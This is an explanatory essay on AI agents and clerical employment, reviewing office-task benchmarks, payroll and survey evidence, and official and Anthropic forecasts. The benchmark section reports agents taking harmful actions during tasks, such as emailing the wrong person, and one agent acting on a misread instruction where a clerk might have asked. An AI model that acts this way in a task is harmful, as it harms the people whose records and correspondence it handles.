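An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using other software. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models as agents in a simulated office with an inbox of 500 emails, a calendar, a customer database, a project board and website statistics. In one task, the agent must check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a half-hour meeting in the first free slot the next day. The test compares the final state of the office with the correct result, regardless of the steps the agent took.

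| Model | Cost of one task, in cents | Tasks completed | Tasks with harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.2 | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6 | 95.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 94.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.2 | 88.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.7 | 78.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.6 | 31.3% | 38.7% |

When Styles and Miller first published the test in 2024, the best model, GPT-4, completed 43 per cent of the 690 tasks and did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26 per cent. Part of the improvement since then comes from corrections to the test, which raised GPT-4's own score by eight points. Newer models may also have seen the answers in training, because the tasks have been public since the test was published. Even so, the best models now rarely fail to book the right slot or find the right customer record,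 which are ordinary clerical tasks.

They are also cheap. The most expensive model in the table costs 35.5 cents per task, which would pay for just under a minute of a clerk's time at the median clerical salary of $47,450 a year. If a task takes a clerk five minutes, the model costs less than a fifth as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of setting up the agent, checking its work and correcting its mistakes, which may be much larger.

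Two other tests from 2026 produced lower scores. *Claw-Eval-Live* (April 2026) has agents carry out workflows modelled on those in real workplaces. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 66.7 per cent of them and GPT-5.4 passed 63.8 per cent. Both models have successors that may do much better, since GPT-5.5 completed 16 percentage points more of the WorkBench tasks than GPT-5.4 did. Work that failed overall could still be partly right, so Opus 4.6 had an average completion score of 83.6 out of 100. Partly finished work may be worth a lot to an employer or nothing, depending on whether a clerk can see where it went wrong.

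*Mind the Gap* (June 2026) tested AI agents on the practical examinations that certify people in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. OpenAI's Codex scored 68.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Code 53.0 per cent, both below the human reference score. The agents wrote programs to edit the files. The programs usually ran, but often failed to use the Office feature that the question required. Some of those mistakes would matter less in an office than in an examination, where a table that looks right may lose marks because it doesn't use the required function.

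### Routine cases and exceptions

A 97.7 per cent completion rate does not mean that an employer could do without 97.7 per cent of the clerks' time, because errors accumulate when one task feeds into the next. If a payroll run depends on ten tasks and an agent gets each one right 97.7 per cent of the time, the whole run will be right only 79 per cent of the time (0.977¹⁰), assuming mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them along the way.

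The failures that remain are also more likely to do harm. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks and took a harmful action in about 13 of those failures, or roughly four in five, compared with fewer than half for GPT-4 in 2024. These figures, from Styles and Miller, contradict their statement that the best agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. There are far fewer harmful actions in total, but a supervisor can no longer assume that an agent in difficulty will simply leave the work undone.

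One of the remaining mistakes was on the task about overdue work. A colleague called Dmitri had nothing overdue, but the agent treated his two unfinished tasks due that day as overdue and booked a meeting. A careful clerk might have asked what "overdue" meant. Asking would earn no credit in WorkBench, which grades only the final state of the office. Other agents compared a percentage with a raw number, or assumed that a search had found everything when the software showed only the first five results.

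The test also contains few real exceptions. Styles and Miller produced ten tasks from each template, so the 690 tasks cover only 69 basic kinds of request. The test's inbox is much smaller and tidier than a real one. A current model can probably handle a supervisor's confused email about a driver's hours, but that is a different kind of test from a clearly worded instruction to book a meeting. None of the three tests covers the driver's telephone call, where the clerk has to decide whom to believe and answer for the decision.

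How much of a clerk's time an agent saves depends on whether it can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 emails about timesheets each month and makes 23 mistakes. If it flags no emails, a clerk who wants to catch the mistakes has to check all 1,000. If it refers 60 doubtful emails to the clerk, including 20 of the 23, the clerk checks only those 60 and three mistakes get through. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, but the clerk checks 94 per cent fewer emails in the second. Cabot Bank's software referred doubtful cheques to clerks in the same way.

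## Office employment since 2022 in payroll and employer records

Employers have been able to buy language models for about four years, long enough for staffing records to show whether clerical jobs are disappearing faster than before. The two official American surveys give conflicting results. Clerical work's share of employment fell by 0.4 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 in the employer survey, but rose by 0.2 points between 2023 and 2025 in the household survey.

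A clear fall in clerical employment would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because clerical work was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Its share of employment in the household survey had been falling by about 0.2 percentage points a year since the early 2000s, partly because of reclassification. The share reported by employers fell about twice as fast between 2023 and 2024, but one year is weak evidence of a new trend.

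### A break in some clerical occupations

The economist Gad Levanon argued in August 2026 that something new had begun. His evidence comes from the employer survey, which covers about 1.1 million workplaces.

An occupation can shrink merely because the industries that employ it are shrinking, so he estimated the two influences separately:

change in employment = industry effect + occupation effect + unexplained remainder

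Suppose half the workers in an occupation are in insurance, where employment grows by 3 per cent a year, and half are in retail, where it falls by 1 per cent. If the occupation grew in line with those industries, it would grow by 1 per cent a year. If it shrinks by 2 per cent instead, the occupation effect is −3 percentage points.

Levanon set the effect for the average job at zero. After adjusting for its industries, an occupation with a score of −1 has grown more slowly than average, but it may still have added workers. He often describes the scores as plain growth or decline, which exaggerates them. He compared 2015–19 with 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic and avoiding a change in the official list of occupations.

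| Occupation or group | 2015–19, % a year | 2023–25, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Office supervisors | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Art and design workers | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |

The 2.9 million customer service representatives account for much of the reversal in the information and record group. Bookkeeping clerks also went from growth to decline. The 2.5 million general office clerks barely changed. Shrinking industries don't explain the pattern, since clerical work as a whole declined by 5.0 per cent before the adjustment and 4.8 per cent after it.

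This is good evidence of a break in customer service employment, but clerical occupations have started to decline at different times since the 1950s, and customer service representatives may simply be the latest to do so. One large occupation can switch suddenly from growth to decline during a long decline in clerical work as a whole.

The timing is also less certain than it appears in the table. The occupation figures for each industry pool three years of employers' returns, so the 2023 figures must include returns from about 2021, and some of the decline may have happened before ChatGPT existed. Levanon concludes that his estimates are a lower bound, because they contain little information from 2025 and none from 2026, when more employers were using AI. He acknowledges, however, that his method can't date the break to generative AI and that several of the declines began earlier. The method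 also covers only about 46 per cent of employment, because he could not separate the two effects for occupations found mostly in one industry.

### Why secretaries might have recovered

Secretaries are the group most often cited as harmed by earlier office machines, so their improvement is the most interesting result in the table. Levanon conjectures that those machines had already taken over the codifiable tasks, and that the remaining secretaries do work that requires judgment and coordination. If he is right, an occupation that has been through one wave of automation should be safer in the next, as optimists argue. He concedes that he came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

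Accounting software had been taking over bookkeeping clerks' codifiable tasks for decades, and the number of accounting clerks fell by about a third between 1980 and 2018. If the secretaries who remained after earlier automation were safe because software had already taken over their codifiable tasks, the remaining bookkeepers should have been just as safe, but their numbers are falling again.

Secretaries also still had codifiable tasks that could be automated. An Associated Press article of July 2026 quotes Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University who used to type up everything said in meetings. Copilot and ChatGPT now take the notes, and she joins in the discussion. "What used to take me hours I'm now done with in under five minutes," she said. Earlier office machines could not do this work because they could not follow a conversation. She has kept her job so far,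 which is consistent with optimistic forecasts, but her case also shows that a task left untouched by earlier automation is not necessarily hard for newer software.

It is unclear whether secretarial employment has recovered. Household survey figures in the same Associated Press article show that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million twenty years later, an average of 2.5 per cent a year. The Economist, which also used the household survey, found a fall of 20 per cent in about three years, or roughly 7 per cent a year. These figures suggest that the decline had sped up, while Levanon's suggest that it had stopped. Adjusting for industry can't explain the difference, because the industries that employ secretaries would have had to shrink by about 8 per cent a year.

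The two surveys may classify the same people differently. An employer might report a worker as an office manager while she describes herself in the household survey as an administrative assistant, or the reverse. Until someone reconciles the counts, the recovery in secretaries' employment is too uncertain to support an argument about what remained after earlier automation.

### Exposure scores and job growth

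Levanon compared two of the best-known exposure scores with growth in 29 groups of white-collar occupations. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation with growth was +0.28 for the Felten scores and +0.05 for the Eloundou scores. If employers had been cutting the jobs with the highest scores, both correlations would have been clearly negative.

With only 29 groups, a correlation has to be above about 0.37 or below about −0.37 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The figures therefore don't establish that exposed occupations grew faster, and the true relationship could even be modestly negative. They are still evidence against using the scores to predict which jobs will disappear first.

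Levanon gives two reasons for the failure. A high score can mean that AI will replace workers or that it will help them, as Eloundou and her co-authors warned. He also thinks the ranking is wrong. Managers rank near the top because judgment counts as one more thing AI might do, and no task list includes being accountable for the result. A study may therefore find no link between exposure and employment only because exposure is a poor measure.

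He proposes codifiability instead. If software takes over a records clerk's codifiable tasks, little of the job remains, whereas a manager who loses the same share of tasks still has to persuade people and answer for decisions. The idea also fits some skilled jobs. There are now fewer translators and fewer programmers who write code to someone else's specification, but more software developers. However, he notes that employers have been relabelling programmers as developers for years.

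Levanon judged which occupations were codifiable after seeing which had shrunk, which weakens this explanation. A fair test would use ratings made beforehand, such as the index of how easily AI can learn each task, in which data entry keyers, payroll clerks and order clerks rank near the top. Codifiability plausibly explains the losses, but until someone runs such a test, it is not a proven way to predict them.

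### Young workers in exposed jobs

The Eloundou scores look more useful when researchers separate workers by age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

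They found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4 per cent. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers who had exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, and there would have been 110 if exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest:

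(110 − 89) ÷ 110 = 19%

The study is known for this 19 per cent shortfall, which stood at 15 per cent in July 2025. Roughly half of the shortfall reflects growth in the less exposed jobs, so young people have not lost 19 per cent of the exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures did not drive it, because young people in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave them, and the drop was no smaller than among those in jobs with little exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have missed much of the change if they had looked only for layoffs. The offices Weinberg studied had shrunk in much the same way.

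The exposed groups mix clerks with software developers and other professionals, so the 19 per cent is not an estimate for clerical work. Some of the additional tests are more relevant to clerks. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and the difference was visible up to the age of 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may give less protection to workers without degrees. Young workers also did worse in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as teller, file clerk, bookkeeping clerk and receptionist.

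The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, as would be expected if AI were replacing young workers. But the study compares occupations that differ in many ways, including one that matters a great deal.

| Other characteristics taken into account | Gap between most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
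| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

These estimates come from firms that ADP had served since 2018. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is not statistically significant at the usual level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the effect of adjusting for education is hard to interpret. Poor schooling during the pandemic may have made young graduates less attractive to employers, which would justify the adjustment. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and then adjusting for education would remove part of the effect being measured.

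*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release, which also makes it harder to attribute to AI. In the ADP records, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points or so of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. A return to normal would have stopped in 2022, so the later fall is one of the stronger arguments that some lasting change is under way, whether or not AI is the cause.

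The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, where the true gap could easily be zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP records and 21.3 in the survey. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where the government had also revised the weights it uses to scale up its sample. The finding is therefore better supported for banks and insurers than for hospitals and schools, which also employ many clerks.

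Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that no single study, including theirs, is definitive. They add that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices since the paper's first version.

### Job advertisements

If the change is mainly in hiring, job advertisements should show it early. In the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found no sign that AI was reducing the total number of advertisements. They compared industries with different rates of AI use from September 2023 to November 2025, then compared more than a million firms by how often their earlier advertisements had asked for AI skills.

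The results for firms were close to zero. Liu and Webber advise against reading them as cause and effect, but if they were causal, AI would have raised the number of job advertisements in 2025 by about 0.1 per cent. The comparison can also miss the employers most likely to replace clerks, because a firm that asks for machine-learning experience is usually building or adapting AI. An insurer that buys a finished chatbot to answer its customers might never advertise for that experience.

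The industry results are less precise. In one typical estimate, an industry in which 10 per cent of businesses use AI could have posted anywhere from about 4 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more job advertisements than one without AI. The totals also don't show which jobs employers are advertising. A bank that drops ten advertisements for clerks and adds ten for engineers has the same total as before, and Liu and Webber say such shifts could hide large losses in some occupations.

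In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared job advertisements for occupations within the same industry in Texas. They used Claude conversations to estimate the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could automate. By early 2025, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 8 per cent fewer advertisements. National data gave similar results.

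Ten percentage points is a large difference in the share of tasks that can be automated. Fewer than 5 per cent of a medical records technician's tasks counted as automatable, which implies about 4 per cent fewer job advertisements than for an occupation with no automatable tasks. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced all online job advertisements in Texas by 2.6 per cent in 2025. The Federal Reserve's comparison of industries could miss an effect that small, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

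The fall in job advertisements may come more from software jobs than from clerical ones, because programmers are overrepresented among Claude's users. Comparing occupations within an industry removes the effect of a general slump in technology companies, but banks and hospitals can also cut back on programmers.

### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

Ratings of exposure can't show whether the employers who hired fewer people were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this with their Danish survey, which found average time savings of 3 per cent. It covered 7,000 workplaces and eleven exposed occupations, including office clerks and customer support workers. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs up to December 2024, and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not,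 before and after ChatGPT appeared.

Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but earlier records show that they already earned more before chatbots existed. After allowing for this, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or working hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent. Total hours also changed in the same way at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as at other workplaces.

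Young workers' employment fell in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, much as in the United States, but the fall was not concentrated at employers that encouraged chatbot use. At those workplaces, the estimates are consistent with a decline of at most a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of employment. Since 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, this could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total fall of about 0.6 points.

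This is the best evidence here against blaming AI for the early losses. However, Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their comparison would miss any employer that stopped recruiting before introducing software because it expected to need fewer people. The estimates for clerks and customer support staff are also much less precise than the average. And the records end in 2024, before agents could reliably complete office tasks by themselves, so the comparison measures the effect of encouraging staff to use a chatbot rather than of handing correspondence over to one.

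In the study, chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, most clearly IT support and, to some extent, office work. Chatbots may have helped newcomers do jobs they would otherwise have struggled with. That would benefit the newcomers but give experienced clerks more competition.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) also finds no decline in payroll employment linked to AI exposure across 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Existing workplaces lost jobs no faster than in 2019–22, and new ones added more jobs than were lost. But payroll totals would look the same whether AI had no effect or was spreading slowly. According to the paper, any sign of an effect should appear first within occupations and in the hiring of newcomers, where the ADP study found one.

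### The Economist's count of white-collar jobs

In January 2026, The Economist used employment since late 2022 to argue that most office workers had little to fear. The United States had gained about 3 million white-collar jobs, counting managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, while blue-collar employment was flat. Across more than 100 large white-collar occupations, employment was up by 4 per cent and pay by 3 per cent after inflation. Only routine back-office work had shrunk, with 13 per cent fewer insurance claims clerks and 20 per cent fewer secretaries.

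The most striking gain in The Economist's analysis was a 21 per cent rise in the number of paralegals, who do much of the document work in law firms. Official annual averages show a 2.6 per cent fall between 2022 and 2025. Both figures come from the household survey, but The Economist used six-month averages of the monthly data. The large difference suggests that the survey includes too few paralegals to give a reliable trend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to use the survey to follow young workers in single occupations.

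In a list of more than 100 occupations, chance alone will make some appear to grow sharply and others appear to shrink sharply. Paralegals and insurance claims clerks are both small occupations, so if the rise in paralegals might be noise, the fall in claims clerks might be too.

Some of the growth may also come from changes in job titles. The Economist found about 30 per cent more project managers, a category that officials added only in 2018. Business and financial occupations as a whole, which include project managers, grew by less than 10 per cent, so some of the new project managers had probably been doing similar work under another title.

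Employment in computer and mathematical occupations rose by 9.8 per cent between 2022 and 2025, less than half the 20.5 per cent rise between 2016 and 2019. Growth also slowed in other broad white-collar groups. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, which could explain some of the slowdown, but the gains since 2022 are still less reassuring than they seem on their own.

Despite these problems, The Economist and Levanon found much the same pattern of shrinking clerical jobs and growing professional ones. One article presents the clerical losses as a limited exception, and the other as the main finding. The growth in managers and lawyers matters little for a forecast about clerks, since few displaced clerks could take those jobs.

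### Over-hiring, interest rates and offshoring

The obvious alternative explanation to AI is over-hiring during the pandemic. A reader of Levanon's article objected that companies had hired more customer service and administrative staff in 2020–22 than they needed, and would have cut back regardless of what AI could do. Companies also have a reason to blame AI, since it sounds better to a board than admitting to a hiring mistake. Levanon can't rule out this explanation with his method, because he left out the years when the over-hiring would have happened.

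Over-hiring during the pandemic may well explain the first cuts, but it becomes a less convincing explanation with each year that the decline continues. There were 7 per cent fewer customer service representatives in 2024 than in 2019, so employers had done more than reverse a pandemic expansion. In the ADP records, young workers' relative position in exposed jobs had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years.

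The wider slump in office industries has several possible explanations. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* reports that employment in finance, information and professional and business services peaked in April 2023 and had fallen by 2 per cent by mid-2026, while employment elsewhere grew by 3.7 per cent. These sectors had gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month over the decade before the peak, then lost 19,000 a month. Axios attributes the change to over-hiring, streamlined procedures and some cost-cutting in anticipation of AI. Such cost-cutting would be an effect of AI even if the software had not yet taken over any work.

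Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and The Economist thinks they may explain the slowdown in entry-level hiring. They almost certainly matter for clerks who process loans, because higher rates cut the number of loans, and Levanon says he can't separate this effect from that of automation in lending jobs. Rates are a weaker explanation for other jobs, because adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap in the ADP records, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect, though, since it is based on the period before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries.

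Offshoring is harder to dismiss, and none of these studies measures it directly. If a company moves its telephone support from Ohio to the Philippines, American payrolls lose the same jobs as if a chatbot had taken the calls. Customer service, the occupation with the clearest break, is also among the easiest to move. The ADP results for jobs that people can't do from home suggest that offshoring isn't the whole explanation, since receptionists and bank tellers have to be on the premises, but it could still explain losses in call centres.

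Technology could also be responsible without generative AI playing much part. Levanon points to self-service websites that reduce calls and accounting software that reconciles records, both of which predate ChatGPT. He thinks AI has sped up automation that was already under way. That is plausible for customer service, where companies such as Klarna have used chatbots on a large scale, but the employer survey does not record which software each employer bought.

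These records all cover years of economic growth. In earlier decades, employers made most of their cuts to routine jobs in and around recessions. Axios warns that white-collar losses could become much worse in the next recession, because employment in these sectors has been falling even as the economy grows.

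## Current forecasts and the use they make of the past

Forecasters work from the same mixed records and disagree mainly about how closely the next decade will resemble earlier ones. The US government's statisticians assume it will resemble them, but the chief executive of Anthropic has warned that it won't. His company's economists have built a model that can produce either outcome.

### The official projection

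The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment Projections* (2026), expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, or 4.0 per cent. This is the largest and fastest decline of any major occupational group, while total employment is projected to grow by 3.5 per cent. The decline is still mild, at about 0.4 per cent a year from a base of about 18.8 million jobs, and would lower the clerical share of all jobs from about 11.0 to 10.2 per cent. In the household survey, the clerical share has fallen more than twice as fast since the early 2000s, although some of that fall was due to reclassification.

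A few small occupations fare much worse. TechInformed, a technology news site, lists projected falls of 34 per cent for typists, nearly 28 per cent for telephone operators and 26 per cent for data entry keyers. The Bureau attributes only part of these falls to AI. It expects automated phone systems to replace operators, for example, and other employees to take over some of the typing.

The Bureau explains in a technical note that it assumes technology and productivity will advance in line with past experience, because its method projects historical relationships forward. If technology advanced much faster, the Bureau says, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The 4 per cent figure is not evidence that AI will change offices gradually, because the Bureau assumed gradual change in producing it.

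The Bureau also assumes full employment in 2035. It first projects how many people will want to work, then sets the number of jobs to match, allowing for a little unemployment as people change jobs. Because this method assumes that other jobs will replace any clerical jobs that disappear, the projection can show which occupations will shrink but not whether displaced clerks will find work.

Faster productivity growth would not necessarily change the employment projection either. If AI raised output per worker by the same proportion in every industry, the Bureau would project more output and the same employment. Only uneven gains would move jobs between industries, and the Bureau says it has no data to estimate those gains.

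Some early data look uneven across industries. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports calculations by the analyst Eric Basmajian. In information, professional services and finance, which use AI the most, output per worker has grown by about 5 per cent a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2 per cent before. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. But a Financial Times analysis dated the change to 2022, well before AI agents, and found little sign of it in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. Output per worker also rises when firms cut staff they should not have hired. The figures are too ambiguous to build a projection on, but they are a reason to doubt that the next ten years will follow the old pattern.

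The Bureau of Labor Statistics does make some allowance for AI. Its staff used the Felten and Eloundou exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, then adjusted the projections where they found convincing evidence. The Bureau's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* explains that they were cautious because displacement usually takes longer than technologists expect, which is a fair reading of the failed forecasts of the 1980s. So far they seem to have chosen the right occupations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent.

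### Customer service, by two official counts

The Bureau projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 141,800 over ten years. The Daily Herald, an American newspaper, reported that the Bureau's employer survey showed a fall of 130,180 in the year to May 2025 alone, which at first sight is nearly the whole decade's projected loss.

Both figures stand up to checking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* shows the number falling from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035. The Daily Herald reports a one-year fall of 4.8 per cent, which implies about 2.71 million jobs in May 2024, a plausible total. Levanon estimates a similar decline from the same survey, 4.2 per cent a year relative to the average job.

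But the two figures measure different things. The projection starts in 2025, after the fall shown in the survey. It also includes self-employed people, whereas the survey counts only employees.

The survey's "single year" is misleading too. As Levanon notes, its data pool three years of employers' returns, and the Bureau cautions against comparing one release with another. Suppose each release were a simple three-year average:

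2025 release − 2024 release = (2023 + 2024 + 2025) ÷ 3 − (2022 + 2023 + 2024) ÷ 3 = (2025 − 2022) ÷ 3

The years that both releases share cancel out, so a fall of 130,000 between releases would be the average yearly fall over three years, or about 390,000 jobs in total. The Bureau's actual weighting is more complicated, but the figure probably reflects changes in 2023 and 2024 as much as changes in the year to May 2025.

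Comparing two rounds of projections is fairer, because both include the self-employed. In the previous round, reported in *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that customer service would lose 153,700 jobs, or 5.5 per cent. That implies a fall from about 2.79 million jobs in 2024 to about 2.64 million in 2034. The next round started from 2.67 million in 2025. Most of the decline projected for ten years had therefore appeared in the figures after one year, and the Bureau responded by projecting a similar percentage fall from the lower level. The projections do not independently confirm the survey, since they take most of their counts from it.

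If the number of representatives kept falling by 4.8 per cent a year, it would be 39 per cent lower by 2035, a loss of more than a million jobs. After even one more such year, employment would have to stay almost level for the following nine for the Bureau's projection to be right. That could happen if employers have finished correcting their pandemic hiring. But if employment kept falling at close to the recent pace, the projection would be far too optimistic within two or three years. Extrapolating from recent trends would also have failed in 2019, when the occupation was growing, because it would have predicted further growth.

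### Anthropic's warnings and its scenarios

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026), describes how his position has changed since then. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. By June he was warning again that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

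The January description is a reason to set history aside, because earlier machines left plenty of other work for displaced clerks and a general substitute for human labor might not. The May argument depends on history repeating itself. Demand would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, which is conceivable for software but not for payslips.

Amodei's five years end in May 2030, so his warning has not failed yet. The short end of his range was much too early, because unemployment was only 4.2 per cent in June 2026. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found much the same with a different measure of exposure.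 Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. This explains why whole occupations have not disappeared, but it does not mean that clerks' jobs are safe. Stenography lost four-fifths of its jobs while people still did some of its tasks. Unemployment rates also leave out some of the harm, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a school leaver who never gets a first office job does not count as an unemployed clerk.

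McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027. His forecast covers one year, so it can't refute Amodei's warning, which covers five years, although the headline on Lichtenberg's article presents it as a refutation. McCrory then helped build a model in which both the forecast and the warning could be right.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030, and attaches no probabilities to them. Compared with an economy without AI, output is 1.6 per cent higher in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial one and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. Nearly all the difference between the three appears after 2027. The model therefore produces little change in unemployment in 2026 in every scenario, so stable figures for that year give little help in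 choosing between them.

Unemployment enters Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario, where it reaches 11.9 per cent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought this scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed. Anthropic sells AI and benefits when people believe it is powerful, but the model's equations and inputs are public, and anyone can change them.

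### From tasks to posts to unemployment

The model is most useful here for separating steps that public argument tends to run together. It starts with the work that people lose:

net work lost = share of work AI can affect × share on which employers use it × share AI does outright × (1 − new tasks per task automated)

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of all work in the economy. Employers use it for 40 per cent of that work, or 12 per cent of the total. AI does three-quarters of this share, or 9 per cent of the total, without a worker. One new task appears for every four automated, so people lose a net 6.75 per cent of their work.

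| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it on which employers use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that AI does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net work lost | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |
| Change in white-collar employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| White-collar unemployment | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
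| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

History offers little evidence about the first line, because older machines could not read free text. The third line comes from current evidence. About half of the conversations on Claude's website look like delegation, where the user hands over a task. The share is about three-quarters for the use that businesses build into their own software.

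Past experience is much more relevant to adoption. Korinek and colleagues cite a census survey in which 18 per cent of American firms were using AI in late 2025, and they assume that those firms used it for only a small part of the work it suited. They also use history to estimate how fast new tasks are created, but that rate has changed. From 1947 to 1987, new tasks appeared roughly as fast as old ones were automated, and from then until 2017 they appeared about half as fast. The modest scenario keeps the recent rate, and the extreme one has no new tasks. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about this rate, which nobody can yet measure for AI.

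In the substantial scenario, the 6.75 per cent of work that is lost all comes from management, professional, sales and office jobs, and amounts to about 11 per cent of the work in them. But employment in those jobs falls by less than 4 per cent, partly because cheaper output raises demand and partly because workers move to the remaining tasks. The model assumes that anyone in the group can take up any of its remaining tasks at the same pay, so a payroll clerk whose post disappears can immediately start doing the work of a lawyer or a manager. That simplification may be acceptable for estimating national output, but it makes the scenarios a poor forecast for clerks, whose employment could fall far more than the white-collar average.

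In the substantial scenario, white-collar employment shrinks by just over 1 per cent a year, well within what attrition could absorb, yet white-collar unemployment still rises by half. Unemployment can grow without mass dismissals because people who leave their jobs find fewer vacancies.

Forecast unemployment also depends on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with white-collar wages that adjust at once. White-collar unemployment was only 2.6 per cent, but pay was 42 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. When wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment reached 24 per cent and pay was slightly higher than without AI. The same technology can therefore lower pay or raise unemployment, so a forecast of unemployment alone may miss most of the harm.

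The model's treatment of job searches is based on American records from 2010 to 2019, when displaced workers were mostly looking for jobs in a growing economy. In those years, 28 per cent of unemployed sales and office workers who found a job took one outside white-collar work, compared with 10 per cent of managers and professionals. The records don't show whether much larger numbers of sales and office workers could make this move, and the two more severe scenarios assume that it would be harder.

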